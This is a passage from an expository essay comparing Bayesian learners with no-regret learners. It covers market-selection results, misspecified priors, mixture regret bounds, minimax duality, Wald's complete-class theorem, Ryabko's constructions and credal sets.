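log (Ann's wealth / Bob's wealth) = Bob's regret − Ann's regret + constant

If it rains in seven rounds out of ten, Ann's split is the best fixed split. Her regret is 0 and Bob's is about 0.82, so she ends up with about 2.3 times his wealth (e^0.82).

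This equation is exact for every sequence of states. An investor survives, meaning that its share of total wealth stays above some positive level, only if its total regret stays within a constant of every rival's. This is much stricter than requiring average regret to go to zero. A learner whose total regret is 9.2 after 10,000 rounds has an average regret below 0.001, but only a ten-thousandth of the wealth of a rival with no regret. Even the constant factor matters, because if one learner's regret grows like log T and another's like 2 · log T, the second learner's share goes to zero.

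In this model, an investor who puts nothing on the state that occurs loses everything and can't recover. Easley and colleagues prevent this by requiring every investor to keep some minimum fraction of their wealth in each asset. This excludes algorithms that put everything on one option at a time, such as exponential weights applied directly to the assets.

### When the Bayesian's prior contains the truth

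A Bayesian investor with a finite list of hypotheses behaves exactly like someone who divides their money among several fund managers and never moves it again. The prior determines how much each manager gets, and each manager splits that money across assets according to one hypothesis. Money grows faster under managers with better hypotheses, and at any time each manager's share of the total equals the posterior probability of their hypothesis.

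If the true probabilities are on the list with a prior of one third, the Bayesian always has at least a third of the wealth it would have had if it had known them from the start. Its regret therefore exceeds an informed investor's by at most log 3, or about 1.1. The informed investor has some regret too, because the best split in hindsight also fits the random variation in the draws. With two states, this regret averages about 0.5 in the long run, so the Bayesian's expected regret is eventually at most about 1.6.

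Without such a list, the best general methods for this market guarantee that regret grows no faster than log T, and simple gradient methods guarantee √T. A learner whose regret actually grows at either rate loses to a Bayesian whose regret has stopped growing. Its wealth relative to the Bayesian's falls roughly like 1/T if its regret grows like log T, and like e^(−√T) if its regret grows like √T.

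This advantage comes from the finite list, not from Bayes' rule alone. A Bayesian who spreads its prior over every possible split also has logarithmic regret, and the Bayesian with the finite list ruins it too. With two states, the Bayesian with the broader prior has roughly a thousandth of its rival's wealth after a million rounds. The finite Bayesian only has to identify the right split from a short list, whereas the others have to estimate a probability ever more precisely.

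In one simulation, the two states had true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and both kinds of learner chose from the same three splits, which gave the first state 0.8, 0.7 or 0.6. The Bayesian still took over the market. But the no-regret learner used UCB, a bandit algorithm that picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate of its reward. In this market, anyone who sees the state can calculate what every split would have earned, so a bandit algorithm ignores most of the evidence. Easley and colleagues chose UCB for simplicity and argue that the rate at which regret grows matters more than the choice of algorithm.

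Two Bayesians can coexist indefinitely if both include the truth among their hypotheses. In another simulation, one investor considered three hypotheses and the other considered the same three plus an extra one. Each gave its hypotheses equal priors, so the true one started with a weight of 1/3 for the first investor and 1/4 for the second. These weights determine their long-run shares of the market, which are 4/7 and 3/7 if they start with equal wealth, so the second investor never makes up for its lower prior on the truth.

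### When the truth is missing

By Berk's theorem, a Bayesian whose finite list of hypotheses excludes the truth settles on the hypothesis nearest to the truth in KL divergence. Its regret then grows by that divergence each round, on average. Because this growth is linear, any no-regret learner eventually takes all the Bayesian's wealth.

Easley and colleagues simulated this with the same true probabilities. The Bayesian's hypotheses gave the first state a probability of 0.8, 0.9 or 0.3, so it settled on 0.8 and lost about 0.028 per round. It competed against UCB, which chose among splits of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3. UCB held almost all the wealth for most of the second half of a million rounds, but during the first 10,000 rounds the Bayesian held half the wealth about half the time. The Bayesian loses about 140 over 5,000 rounds, so UCB must have lost at least that much early on by trying bad splits.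 UCB's list also included the true split, so the simulation is a weak illustration of learning without a correct model. The theorem is more general, because the gradient methods don't need a list of splits.

How long the Bayesian lasts depends on the size of its error. Let ε be the total variation distance between the truth and its nearest hypothesis. The KL divergence is then at least 2ε², so a rival whose regret after τ rounds is f(τ) typically overtakes the Bayesian no later than when

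f(τ) = 2ε² · τ + R

where R is the small regret of an informed investor. An example with ε = 0.01 is a fair coin and a Bayesian who is certain that the chance of heads is 0.51. This error costs 0.0002 per round. If the rival's regret is √τ, and we ignore R, the Bayesian falls behind when √τ = 0.0002 · τ. This gives √τ = 5,000, or 25 million rounds.

| Rival's regret | Bound on survival time | Rounds when ε = 0.01 |
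|---|---|---|
| 1 | order of 1/ε² | 5,000 |
| log τ | order of 1/ε³ | about 55,000 |
| √τ | order of 1/ε⁴ | 25 million |

Investors who trade once a day would take 68,000 years to complete 25 million rounds, while a program that trades every second would take less than ten months. If the error is ten times as large, the Bayesian's lead over the √τ rival lasts only 2,500 rounds. A slightly misspecified Bayesian can therefore lead for longer than matters in practice, or only briefly, depending on how often it acts and how good its rivals are.

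A Bayesian with the truth in its prior can still do poorly if it makes mistakes in updating. Easley and colleagues consider a learner that in each round is equally likely to give the new observation slightly too much weight and its existing beliefs slightly too little, or the reverse. Each round multiplies its accumulated evidence, measured in log odds, by 1 − η or 1 + η. These errors average out to zero, but one of each multiplies the old evidence by (1 + η)(1 − η) = 1 − η², which is less than 1, so old evidence fades. With η = 0.1, evidence typically retains less than 1% of its original weight after 1,000 rounds. The learner's beliefs keep fluctuating with recent events, so its regret grows linearly.

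The theorem shows that growth is linear but doesn't give the rate, which could be tiny. With η = 0.01, the learner effectively remembers about 20,000 observations, normally far more than it needs to distinguish a probability of 0.7 from one of 0.6. The result is a serious concern for learners that make large errors or run for an extremely long time, but not obviously for others.

### Keeping a Bayesian learner from getting stuck

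When Easley and colleagues revised their paper in 2026, they added two methods meant to keep the Bayesian's speed while making it more robust. One is for a world whose probabilities sometimes change. Suppose a state has probability 3/4 for 2,000 rounds and 1/4 for the next 1,000, and a Bayesian considers both hypotheses. By the time of the change, the log odds in favor of 3/4 are about 1,100. They then fall as fast as they rose, so the Bayesian would need another 2,000 rounds before it began to favor 1/4. It therefore loses about 0.55 per round throughout the last 1,000 rounds.

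Their remedy is to add 1/t² to every hypothesis's weight after the Bayesian update in round t, then rescale the weights to sum to one. At round 2,000, the neglected hypothesis still has a weight of at least one in 8 million, and the evidence can overcome this low weight in about 30 rounds. Adding the weights does little harm because they shrink fast enough for their total to stay finite. With high probability, regret is bounded by a constant if the probabilities never change and grows like n · log T if there are n periods with different probabilities. Regret is measured against an investor who knows the periods in advance. The method still requires the list of hypotheses to include the true probabilities for every period.

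They propose running a no-regret algorithm alongside the Bayesian when the Bayesian's list may not contain the truth. The investor follows the Bayesian until its total score falls behind the no-regret algorithm's by a threshold, and then switches permanently. The threshold grows slightly faster than √t, which keeps the probability of ever switching to at most 1/T if the list contains the truth. In that case, expected regret also stays below a constant. For any sequence of states, regret is at most the no-regret algorithm's plus roughly the threshold, so average regret still goes to zero.

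This shows that an agent can have both constant regret when its prior is right and an agnostic guarantee when it is wrong. The protection can come very late, though. With equal priors, a minimum of 10% in each asset and a horizon of a million rounds, the simulated Bayesian that settled on 0.8 when the truth was 0.7 switches to the fallback after about 560,000 rounds, if the fallback's own regret is negligible. By then its regret is about 15,800, which is only 0.016 per round when averaged over the million rounds. But because wealth compounds, the investor is ruined, with e^(−15,800) times the wealth the fallback would have earned.

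### Traders who under-react

Economists often find that people change their beliefs less than Bayes' rule prescribes, and they usually treat this as a bias. Massari (2025), in *Under-reaction*, argues that it is a robust response to misspecification. After each observation, his under-reacting trader moves only a fraction α of the way to the Bayesian posterior:

new belief = (1 − α) · old belief + α · Bayesian posterior

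In his example, a coin is fair, but both traders think its chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.7. The Bayesian becomes certain of 0.4, the nearer hypothesis. Once it is nearly certain, a head and a tail together multiply the small remaining weight on 0.7 by (0.7/0.4) · (0.3/0.6) = 0.875, so that weight shrinks. For a trader with α = 0.2, each of these factors is only a fifth as far from 1, and their product is 1.15 · 0.9 = 1.035, so the small weight on 0.7 grows. This trader never settles on 0.4, and its forecasts are mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, closer to the truth than the Bayesian's.

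Massari proves that the Bayesian loses all its wealth to the under-reacting trader if some mixture of the hypotheses is closer to the truth than any single hypothesis and if α is small enough. In the coin example, any α below 2/3 is small enough. Tempering, as in SafeBayes, would only delay the Bayesian's convergence to 0.4.

Under-reaction also has a limited downside, because the trader never loses everything to a Bayesian with the same prior, whatever sequence of states occurs. With two equally likely hypotheses, α = 0.2, logarithmic utility and equal starting wealth, the trader always has at least (1/2)⁵, or 1/32, of the Bayesian's wealth. If one of the hypotheses is true, both learn it quickly and survive.

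Massari argues that adding every mixture to the Bayesian's prior slows its learning so much that the under-reacting trader drives it out of the market when one of the original hypotheses is true. He adds that a Bayesian who is certain that the truth is among its hypotheses has no reason to add more. That is right about someone who takes the prior literally, but a person designing a learning system can know that its prior is incomplete and extend it for that reason.

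The same update also appears in the literature on regret, as Bottazzi, Giachini and Ottaviani (2023), in *Market selection and learning under model misspecification*, point out. Orseau, Lattimore and Legg (2019), in *Soft-Bayes*, were looking for a fast way to combine N forecasters and do nearly as well as the best fixed mixture of them, on any sequence of data. They describe their algorithm as "slowing down Bayes" so that it doesn't concentrate too quickly on one promising forecaster. If the algorithm's learning rate, which plays the role of α, suits the number of rounds, its regret is at most

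2 · √(T · N · ln N) + ln N

For two forecasters and a million rounds, this bound is about 2,400, while the Bayesian with the fair coin would have a regret of about 20,000. But the bound requires a learning rate of about 0.0006, far lower than 0.2. If a trader keeps α at 0.2, its forecasts fluctuate forever, so its regret against the best mixture also grows linearly, though more slowly than the Bayesian's. A true no-regret learner would eventually ruin this trader as well.

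### Other markets

The result that no-regret learners beat misspecified Bayesians depends heavily on the draws being independent. No strategy can then have a higher expected growth rate than a certain fixed split, and the comparator class contains every fixed split, so the problem is in effect realizable for the no-regret learner. Suppose instead that rain and dry weather are equally common but each day's weather has a 90% chance of matching the day before. A Bayesian who is certain that this chance is 80% has a misspecified prior, but its expected growth rate is still about 0.33 per round higher than that of the best fixed split, which is half and half. It will therefore ruin any learner that settles near that split.

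Bottazzi and colleagues found a similar reversal in simulations with four traders, whose two hypotheses gave the first state a probability of 0.3 or 0.8. When the draws were independent and the true probability was 0.6, the winner was a trader who averaged the last ten forecasts of an under-reacting learner. They then made the states persistent, so that the first state had a probability of 0.75 after itself and 0.15 after the other state. In this setting, a Bayesian who used only the latest state held nearly the whole market within 100 rounds. It gave the first state a probability of about 0.66 after itself and 0.41 after the other state. These forecasts are crude, but they are higher when the true probability is higher, whereas the ordinary Bayesian settled on 0.3.

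The paper concludes that misspecification makes it hard to rank learning rules in general. However, a trader who knows what every rival believes can survive on every sequence of outcomes by treating the rivals' forecasts as hypotheses and applying Bayes' rule to them, because the trader's regret then stays within a constant of each rival's.

This kind of market also avoids the main difficulties for regret guarantees. Trades affect prices but not the states, so the environment doesn't change in response to a learner's actions, and the minimum holdings remove the trap. Investors also take prices as given, although one who owns half the market could gain by considering how its own trades move prices. Outside investment, a slower learner may do well. For example, a shop that takes a little longer than its competitor to learn what prices to set can still make a profit every day. Easley and colleagues'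 result applies most directly where present gains determine how much an agent can stake later.

Investors' preferences can matter more than their learning rules. In the main model, all investors want their wealth to grow as fast as possible and reinvest everything. In the more general markets that Bottazzi and colleagues study, patience and accuracy trade off one for one on a logarithmic scale. The 0.01 error about the coin lowers growth by 0.0002 per round, so an investor can offset it by reinvesting 99.02% of its wealth each round against an accurate rival's 99%. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) reports that if preferences differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs are persistently and substantially wrong can dominate a market. If preferences are identical, such investors eventually disappear, but in realistic calibrations the process is "excessively slow".

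## Whether a regret guarantee hides a prior

A Bayesian can answer the argument from misspecification by saying that low regret is Bayesianism under another name. In support, the most popular no-regret algorithm becomes Bayes' rule for one choice of loss, and under fairly general conditions the smallest possible worst-case regret equals the regret of a Bayesian with a particular prior. Neither fact is in doubt, but it is much less clear that either helps an agent whose prior excludes the truth.

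### What a mixture guarantees on any sequence

Suppose a Bayesian gives hypotheses 1, 2, 3 and so on prior weights wₖ that sum to one. Before each observation, it averages the hypotheses' forecasts, weighting each by its posterior probability. Multiplying together the probabilities it gave to the observations that actually occurred yields the probability that the whole mixture assigned to the sequence at the start:

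Q(x₁…x_T) = Σ wₖ · Pₖ(x₁…x_T)

No term in the sum is negative, so Q is at least as large as any single term wₖ · Pₖ. Taking negative logarithms turns these probabilities into log losses:

log loss of the mixture ≤ log loss of hypothesis k + ln(1/wₖ)

This proof covers every sequence and every hypothesis, and it assumes nothing about what generated the data. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, prove the result for equal weights and call it "arguably the simplest result one can imagine in online learning". With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of the best hypothesis by at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is 0.000007 nats per observation over a million observations. Demski and Garrabrant had this guarantee in mind. Premise 2 is therefore too strong if it implies that a misspecified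 Bayesian has no guarantees left.

The bound also gives the prior a meaning that holds even when every hypothesis is false. The weight wₖ determines the most the learner can lose by not relying on hypothesis k from the start. This maximum is 0.7 nats for a weight of one half and 13.8 nats for a weight of one in a million. Under Solomonoff's universal prior, the maximum is the length in bits of the shortest program for the hypothesis.

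Forecasters that don't explicitly use a prior face the same limits. Suppose there are four hypotheses, each certain of a different sequence, so that each has zero log loss on its own sequence. Any forecaster gives these four sequences probabilities that sum to at most one. If its regret on sequence k is rₖ, it gave that sequence a probability of e^(−rₖ), so the four numbers e^(−rₖ) also sum to at most one, as prior weights do. A forecaster that keeps its regret against the first hypothesis down to 0.1 nats has a probability of only 0.095 left for the other three sequences, so its regret against at least one of them must be 3.4 nats or more. For log loss, then, a regret guarantee does hide something with the form of a prior. But these numbers reflect how much regret the forecaster risks against each comparator, and they don't require anyone to believe that any of the hypotheses is true.

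### Exponential weights and Bayes' rule

Exponential weights gives option k a weight proportional to exp(−η · Lₖ), where Lₖ is the option's total loss. If the options are hypotheses and the loss is log loss, Lₖ is the negative logarithm of the probability that hypothesis k gave to the data D, so

exp(−η · Lₖ) = P(D | k)^η

With a learning rate of 1, this is the likelihood, and the normalized weights are the posterior from a uniform prior. Foster and Rakhlin note that if the learner averages the forecasts using these weights, instead of picking one at random, its forecast is exactly the Bayesian mixture. To use another prior, the learner starts with unequal weights. Other learning rates give the tempered posterior that Grünwald and van Ommen used.

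This also explains why log loss allows constant regret when other losses do not. The √T in the general bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows an error of up to η²/8 per round. With log loss and η = 1, the proof doesn't need that inequality, because each round multiplies the total weight by exactly the probability that the mixture gave to the outcome, and the negative logarithm of this probability is the mixture's loss. No error accumulates, so the regret bound is just ln N.

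For other losses, Terenin and Negrea (2025), in *An Adversarial Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Full-information Online Learning*, write that the update "resembles, but does not correspond" to Bayesian learning, because the learning rate makes the learner give the data less weight. A Bayesian can restore the correspondence by inventing a likelihood. Suppose a learner predicts coin tosses and loses 1 for each wrong prediction. Its weights on "heads" and "tails" always equal the posterior of a Bayesian who considers two coins, one that lands heads with probability 1/(1 + e^(−η)) and one with the opposite bias. For 10,000 tosses, the best learning rate is about 0.0235, so the two coins land heads with probability 50.6% and 49.4%. For a million tosses, the probabilities become 50.06% and 49.94%.

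This makes little sense as a belief about coins, since a coin's bias doesn't depend on how many times someone plans to toss it. The learner also uses Thompson sampling instead of maximizing expected reward under this posterior, calling heads with probability equal to the posterior weight of the first coin. A Bayesian who maximized expected reward would always call whichever side had come up more often, and would be defenseless against Nachbar's contrary opponent.

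### Which loss and which comparators

The mixture bound limits regret only in log loss, and only relative to the learner's own hypotheses, so it can hold even when a misspecified Bayesian predicts badly. For example, the learner whose two hypotheses give the 70% coin a 0.45 or 0.9 chance of heads ends up calling tails on every toss. Over 10,000 tosses, this learner's regret depends heavily on how we measure it.

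| Loss | Comparators | Regret over 10,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Its own two hypotheses | At most 0.7 |
| Log loss | Every fixed chance of heads | About 1,270 |
| Wrong calls | "Always heads" and "always tails" | About 4,000 |

The market result of Easley and colleagues measures log loss against a wider class than the misspecified Bayesian investor's own list of splits, because the comparators include the true split, which the list omits. The investor's log loss never exceeds that of any split on the list by more than a constant.

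A misspecified Bayesian with finitely many hypotheses is therefore already a no-regret learner, but the loss may not be one it cares about, and the comparators may all be poor. A different prior wouldn't help the coin learner, because any prior that gives both hypotheses some weight eventually leads to the same calls. To do better, the learner would have to change the loss it learns from or add hypotheses.

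### What the comparator class assumes

A regret bound assumes nothing about the environment, but low regret is of little use unless some comparator does well. Suppose someone writes down a million rules for calling coin tosses. A learner using exponential weights makes at most about 263 more wrong calls than the best of these rules on any sequence of 10,000 tosses. But any one rule is right at least 60% of the time on fewer than one in 10^86 of the possible sequences, and at least one of the million rules does that well on fewer than one in 10^80. On almost every sequence, the bound therefore guarantees little more than guessing would provide. Anyone who expects the learner to do well is assuming that the world is one of the rare exceptions, and a prior expresses much the same kind of assumption.

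The assumption is far weaker than realizability, though. The rule "always heads" does well on any sequence with plenty of heads, whatever produced it, while a hypothesis is true only if it gives the right probability for every toss after every history. A simple rule can therefore work in an environment much too complicated for the agent to describe. The assumption is also easier to check afterwards. After 10,000 tosses, anyone can count how often the best rule was right, but no finite record can prove a probabilistic hypothesis true.

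A critic who suspects that choosing a comparator class amounts to choosing a prior is partly right, because both choices express a guess about the world. The Bayesian guesses that one of the hypotheses is true, and the regret theorist that one of the strategies will work.

### The least favorable prior

Another route from regret to priors treats learning as a game. The agent picks a strategy to keep its regret low, and an imaginary opponent, whom game theorists call nature, picks the environment to make it high. Minimax duality is the equation

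min over strategies of [max over environments of regret] = max over priors of [min over strategies of expected regret]

The left side is the lowest worst-case regret that any strategy can achieve. On the right side, nature draws the environment from a prior that the agent knows, so acting as a Bayesian with that prior is optimal. The least favorable prior is the one that maximizes the regret of a Bayesian who knows it.

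Suppose an agent must choose once between two doors. In environment A, the left door gives a reward of 1 and the right door gives nothing. In environment B, the right door gives a reward of 3 and the left door gives nothing. If the agent goes left with probability q, its expected regret is 1 − q in A and 3q in B. The worst-case regret is lowest when the two are equal, at q = 1/4, where the regret is 0.75.

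Now suppose the agent knows that nature chooses A with probability π. Going left has an expected regret of 3(1 − π), and going right has an expected regret of π. The worst π for the agent is 3/4, where the two are equal and its expected regret is again 0.75.

Half of the equation holds without special conditions. An average can't exceed a maximum, so a policy's expected regret under any prior is at most its regret in the worst environment. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that a fixed policy's expected regret under the worst prior equals its regret in the worst environment, because a prior can put all its weight on that environment.

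The other half can fail unless further conditions hold. John von Neumann proved it for finite games in 1928. Bubeck, Koren and colleagues (*Bandit Convex Optimization*, 2015) use Maurice Sion's generalization, which requires that both players can mix their strategies, that one player's set of strategies is compact (roughly, that it contains its own limits), and that the payoffs satisfy a weak form of continuity. Foster, Kakade and colleagues (*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, 2021) show that finitely many decisions, bounded rewards and countably many outcomes in each environment are enough. They expect weaker conditions to suffice, but warn that such theorems are subtler when the learner sees only part of the outcome. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) proves a version for bandit problems that change over time, under conditions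 it calls "stringent".

Learning theorists use duality mainly as a tool for proofs. Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues (2009), in *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality*, used it to bound regret without constructing an algorithm. Bubeck and colleagues applied it to a problem in which a player picks a number between 0 and 1 in every round and learns only the loss at that point. An adversary can change the bowl-shaped loss curve each round. Simple methods guaranteed regret of about T^(2/3) over T rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. Bubeck and colleagues designed a variant of Thompson sampling whose regret is only about √T under any known prior over whole sequences of loss curves. By duality, some strategy must do as well against every sequence, but the proof doesn't show what that strategy is.

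### Why this prior is not a belief

The door example shows how little the least favorable prior resembles a belief, which should respond to evidence. The prior gives A a probability of 3/4 only because B has the larger prize. If the prize in B rises from 3 to 9, its probability for A rises to 9/10, although nobody has learned anything about which environment is real.

With π = 3/4, both doors look equally good, so the prior doesn't determine which one the agent should choose. A Bayesian with this prior could always go left, and its regret in environment B would then be 3, four times what the minimax strategy guarantees.

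The mismatch is even greater in repeated problems. Terenin and Negrea study a learner with a prior over the adversary's future moves. Their method produces a prior under which future rewards are random noise with the same average for every option. In each round, the learner simulates the rest of the game from this prior, adds the simulated rewards to each option's actual total so far, and picks the option with the highest sum. This is a version of Hannan's technique of adding noise to past totals, and its regret over T rounds with N options grows at the best possible rate, √(T · ln N).

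Yet an agent who believed this prior would see no point in learning, because it would expect past rewards to be useless for predicting future ones. Terenin and Negrea observe that all strategies have the same expected regret against such an adversary. They split the learner's regret into the amount it expected under the prior and the excess that arises because the real adversary differs from the one it assumed. The guarantee holds because a separate proof bounds this excess for every sequence. *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning* (2023) likewise uses worst-case beliefs and Bayesian posteriors as tools for constructing algorithms.

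A strategy with the best worst-case loss may also fail to learn things that an ordinary Bayesian would. *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors* (Ryabko, 2019) gives an example in which the data can be any sequence of 0s and 1s that is all 0s from some point on. For any fixed length n, all 2ⁿ beginnings are possible, so no forecaster can guarantee a log loss below n bits. Always assigning probability 1/2 to each symbol achieves this minimum at every n, but it still loses one bit per symbol after a million 0s in a row. Because there are only countably many such sequences, a Bayesian can give each one a positive prior weight, and its total loss then stays below a constant that depends on the sequence.

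### Wald's complete-class theorem

Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory, derived a prior from admissibility, a much weaker requirement than minimizing worst-case regret. A procedure is admissible if no other procedure dominates it. One procedure dominates another if its expected loss is no higher in any environment and lower in at least one. Any sensible agent would want to avoid a dominated procedure.

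According to Wald's complete-class theorem, every admissible procedure is Bayesian, meaning it minimizes expected loss under some prior. Duanmu and Roy (2016) explain in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* that this holds whenever there are finitely many environments and losses are finite. Conversely, a procedure is admissible if it minimizes expected loss under a prior that gives every environment positive probability.

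We can see why with two environments, A and B, by plotting each procedure as a point whose coordinates are its expected losses in A and in B. An agent can randomize between procedures, so the points form a convex region, and the admissible procedures lie along its lower-left edge. We can draw a straight line through any point on this edge so that the whole region lies on one side of the line, and the line's slope gives the ratio of the two prior probabilities.

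If the loss is regret, the edge in the door example is the straight segment from (1, 0) to (0, 3). Every value of q is therefore admissible and optimal under the same prior, which gives A a probability of 3/4. By the theorem, the cautious agent and the one that always goes left are equally Bayesian.

The theorem can fail with infinitely many environments, and Duanmu and Roy note that it already fails when the unknown quantity can be any point in ordinary finite-dimensional space. It holds again under compactness and continuity assumptions. Without them, statisticians have to use limits of Bayesian procedures, or "improper" priors whose total weight is infinite. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) calls the connection between admissibility and Bayes optimality "somewhat fragile" and restores it by allowing infinitesimal probabilities.

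Even where the theorem holds, it shows only that an admissible agent acts as if it had a prior. Duanmu and Roy define expected loss under a prior "irrespective of the interpretation" of the prior, and the proof needs only a set of weights. The agent may be unable to compute these weights. The weights also cover only the environments the analyst listed, so the theorem implies nothing about any others.

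A prior that covers every possible sequence may still be useless for learning. A fair-coin prior over 10,000 tosses gives each sequence a probability of 2^(−10,000), so it contains a grain of truth, since the true sequence has positive probability. The mixture bound then limits log loss to 10,000 · ln 2, about 6,931 nats, which is what a forecaster loses by saying "50%" every time. Finding a prior behind a no-regret learner therefore doesn't restore the guarantees lost to misspecification.

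### A class that no mixture can match

The mixture bound requires the hypothesis to have positive weight, so it doesn't cover priors over uncountable classes, such as the set of all sequences with some property. Ryabko asks how well Bayesian mixtures can do for arbitrary classes of this kind, and the answer depends on whether the truth is in the class.

If it is, Bayesian prediction is nearly as good as anything else. Take any class C, with no restrictions at all, and any predictor ρ, Bayesian or not. Ryabko proves that there is a Bayesian mixture ν over countably many members of C such that, for every μ in C and every n,

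Lₙ(μ, ν) ≤ Lₙ(μ, ρ) + 8 log₂ n + O(log log n)

Here Lₙ(μ, ρ) is the total KL divergence, in bits, between μ's forecasts and ρ's over the first n symbols, when μ generates the data. Over a million symbols, the main extra term is about 160 bits, or 0.00016 bits per symbol. Ryabko doesn't know whether the logarithm is necessary, but he shows that no constant could replace it for every class.

The theorem holds even if no predictor can learn the truth perfectly. For example, let C contain every definite sequence of 0s and 1s in which one third of the symbols are 1s in the long run. The best worst-case predictor gives each symbol a one-third chance of being 1, and loses about 0.918 bits per symbol. A mixture can match this even though each of its hypotheses is certain of a single sequence. There are only about 2^(0.918n) typical beginnings of length n, so a mixture that includes one sequence for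 each beginning, with equal weights, loses about 0.918n bits.

If the truth can lie outside the class C, the members of C serve only as comparators. Ryabko proves that for some uncountable classes, every Bayesian mixture over the class has linear regret even though another predictor has sublinear regret. *Things Bayes can't do* (2016) announced this result earlier.

His construction uses the symbols 0, 1 and 2. Each comparator has its own sequence of 0s and 1s, in which, say, 11% of the symbols are 1s. While the data match its sequence, the comparator forecasts a 1 with probability 0.11 and a 0 with probability 0.89, without using the sequence to predict the next symbol. After the first mismatch, it always predicts 2.

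If the data follow one of these sequences, the matching comparator loses 0.5 bits per symbol. An ordinary coin that isn't in the class, with an 11% chance of 1, loses the same amount. Ryabko averages this coin with two other predictors, one for sequences that end in 2s forever and one that treats all three symbols as equally likely. Whatever the data, the regret of this average against every comparator grows more slowly than the number of symbols.

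A Bayesian mixture of the comparators does much worse. Suppose its prior weights each sequence by its probability under the coin, and a 1 has just appeared. Of the comparators that matched the data until then, 89% by weight had a 0 in that position, so they no longer match. But they gave the 1 the same probability as the others did, so Bayes' rule has not lowered their weight. Those that stopped matching now all predict a 2, so the mixture gives 2 a probability of 0.89, though the data never contain a 2. Errors like this one add another 0.5 bits per symbol to its loss on average, so the mixture loses one bit per symbol, the same as guessing between 0 and 1 at random. No other prior does better on average, because there are about 2^(n/2) typical beginnings of length n and their weights can't sum to more than one.

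Ryabko argues that the failure extends to other ways of combining the comparators, including the expert-advice methods from the regret literature. This follows immediately for exponential weights with log loss and a learning rate of 1, because that method is the same mixture. For other methods he has no proof, but his intuition is that any method that favored the comparators enough to succeed here would fail for some other class. The theorem is therefore poor evidence that no-regret algorithms can succeed where Bayesian ones can't.

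The theorem doesn't apply directly to real agents. The hypotheses a computer can run are countable, since each needs a program. A mixture can give each hypothesis in a countable class a positive weight, and the mixture bound then keeps its regret against that hypothesis below a constant. But the constant can be very large. About 2^500 comparators are distinguishable in the first 1,000 symbols of Ryabko's example. A mixture of just these would have a constant of about 500 bits for each, and its regret could grow steadily through all 1,000 symbols.

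### Enlarging the class

The predictor that succeeds in Ryabko's example is itself a Bayesian mixture, but over hypotheses outside the original class. He therefore advises enlarging the class until it includes whatever generates the data, even if this means some average loss will always remain. He writes that his conclusions are "not about Bayesian versus non-Bayesian inference".

*Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures* (2024) reports a similar result for families of distributions that vary smoothly with a few parameters. Unless the family is an exponential family, no prior confined to it achieves the best worst-case regret in the long run, but a prior over a slightly larger family can.

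Premise 1 seems to rule out Ryabko's advice, because a class that includes the real world would contain hypotheses that the agent can't compute. His answer is to treat whatever the agent can't model as an arbitrary sequence. For example, a forecaster might understand how a market behaves after a sharp fall in prices but have no idea what it does at other times. Its class would then combine its model of the aftermath with every possible sequence for the rest. It can put a prior on the rest by forecasting fair coin flips, which is equivalent to a uniform mixture over all infinite sequences, including ones that no computer could produce. So an agent can easily compute a mixture even if it couldn't run the individual hypotheses.

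That weakens premise 1 somewhat, but the agent learns nothing about the part it treats as coin flips. Ryabko's theorems also cover only prediction with log loss, and he leaves other losses as an open question. Forecasting a fair coin is safe under log loss, because the loss is exactly one bit per symbol whatever happens, but it isn't safe for an agent that acts on the forecast. A Bayesian who treats an unknown part of the world as fair coin flips will accept any bet on it at better than even odds, and an opponent who controls that part can make the Bayesian lose every time.

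## Choosing with a set of probabilities in place of one prior

A Bayesian who treats an unfamiliar yes-or-no question as a fair coin flip accepts the same bets as someone who has watched a fair coin for thousands of flips. Some philosophers, statisticians and economists think the two have different beliefs and that a single probability can't express the difference. They let an agent hold a set of probability distributions instead of just one, and they have proposed several rules for choosing with such a set.

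### Sets of probabilities and worst cases

In the 1970s, the philosopher Isaac Levi developed the idea of a credal set, a convex set of probability distributions that together represent one uncertain belief. A convex set contains every mixture of its members. The statistician Peter Walley explained such sets in terms of prices. Suppose an agent's credal set puts the chance of heads anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and a ticket pays 1 on heads. The agent will buy the ticket for less than 0.3 and sell it for more than 0.7. Between those prices it need not do either, whereas a Bayesian has the same price for buying and selling.

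This leaves open what the agent should do when it has to choose. Levi's rule discards any option that no distribution in the set makes best, but at a price of 0.5 both buying and not buying survive. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms in 1989 for a rule that always gives an answer, maxmin expected utility. For a credal set C, it assigns each option f the value

V(f) = min over p in C of E_p[u(f)]

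where E_p is the expected value under p and u is utility. The agent picks the option with the highest V. The ticket on heads is worth 0.3 to this agent, and so is a ticket on tails.

These values violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Suppose the agent is indifferent between the heads ticket and a certain 0.3. Independence then requires it to be indifferent between two fair lotteries, one between the heads ticket and the tails ticket, and the other between a certain 0.3 and the tails ticket. The first wins half the time whatever the coin's bias, so it is worth 0.5. The second is worth only 0.3, because a sure payoff doesn't hedge the tails ticket as the heads ticket does. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only for mixtures with a sure payoff, a weaker axiom they call certainty independence. They add another axiom under which the agent never dislikes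 hedging.

If the true distribution is in C, the agent's real expected utility is at least V(f). Otherwise there is no such guarantee, so a credal set can be misspecified just as a prior can. The theory also doesn't explain how to choose the set. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) points out that Gilboa and Schmeidler's set is purely subjective, with no formal connection to the agent's information. If the agent can randomize, minimax duality implies that its best choice is also best for a Bayesian who believes some particular distribution in C. That distribution is something like a prior, but it changes with the options on offer, so it isn't a settled belief.

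### A bet against a predictor

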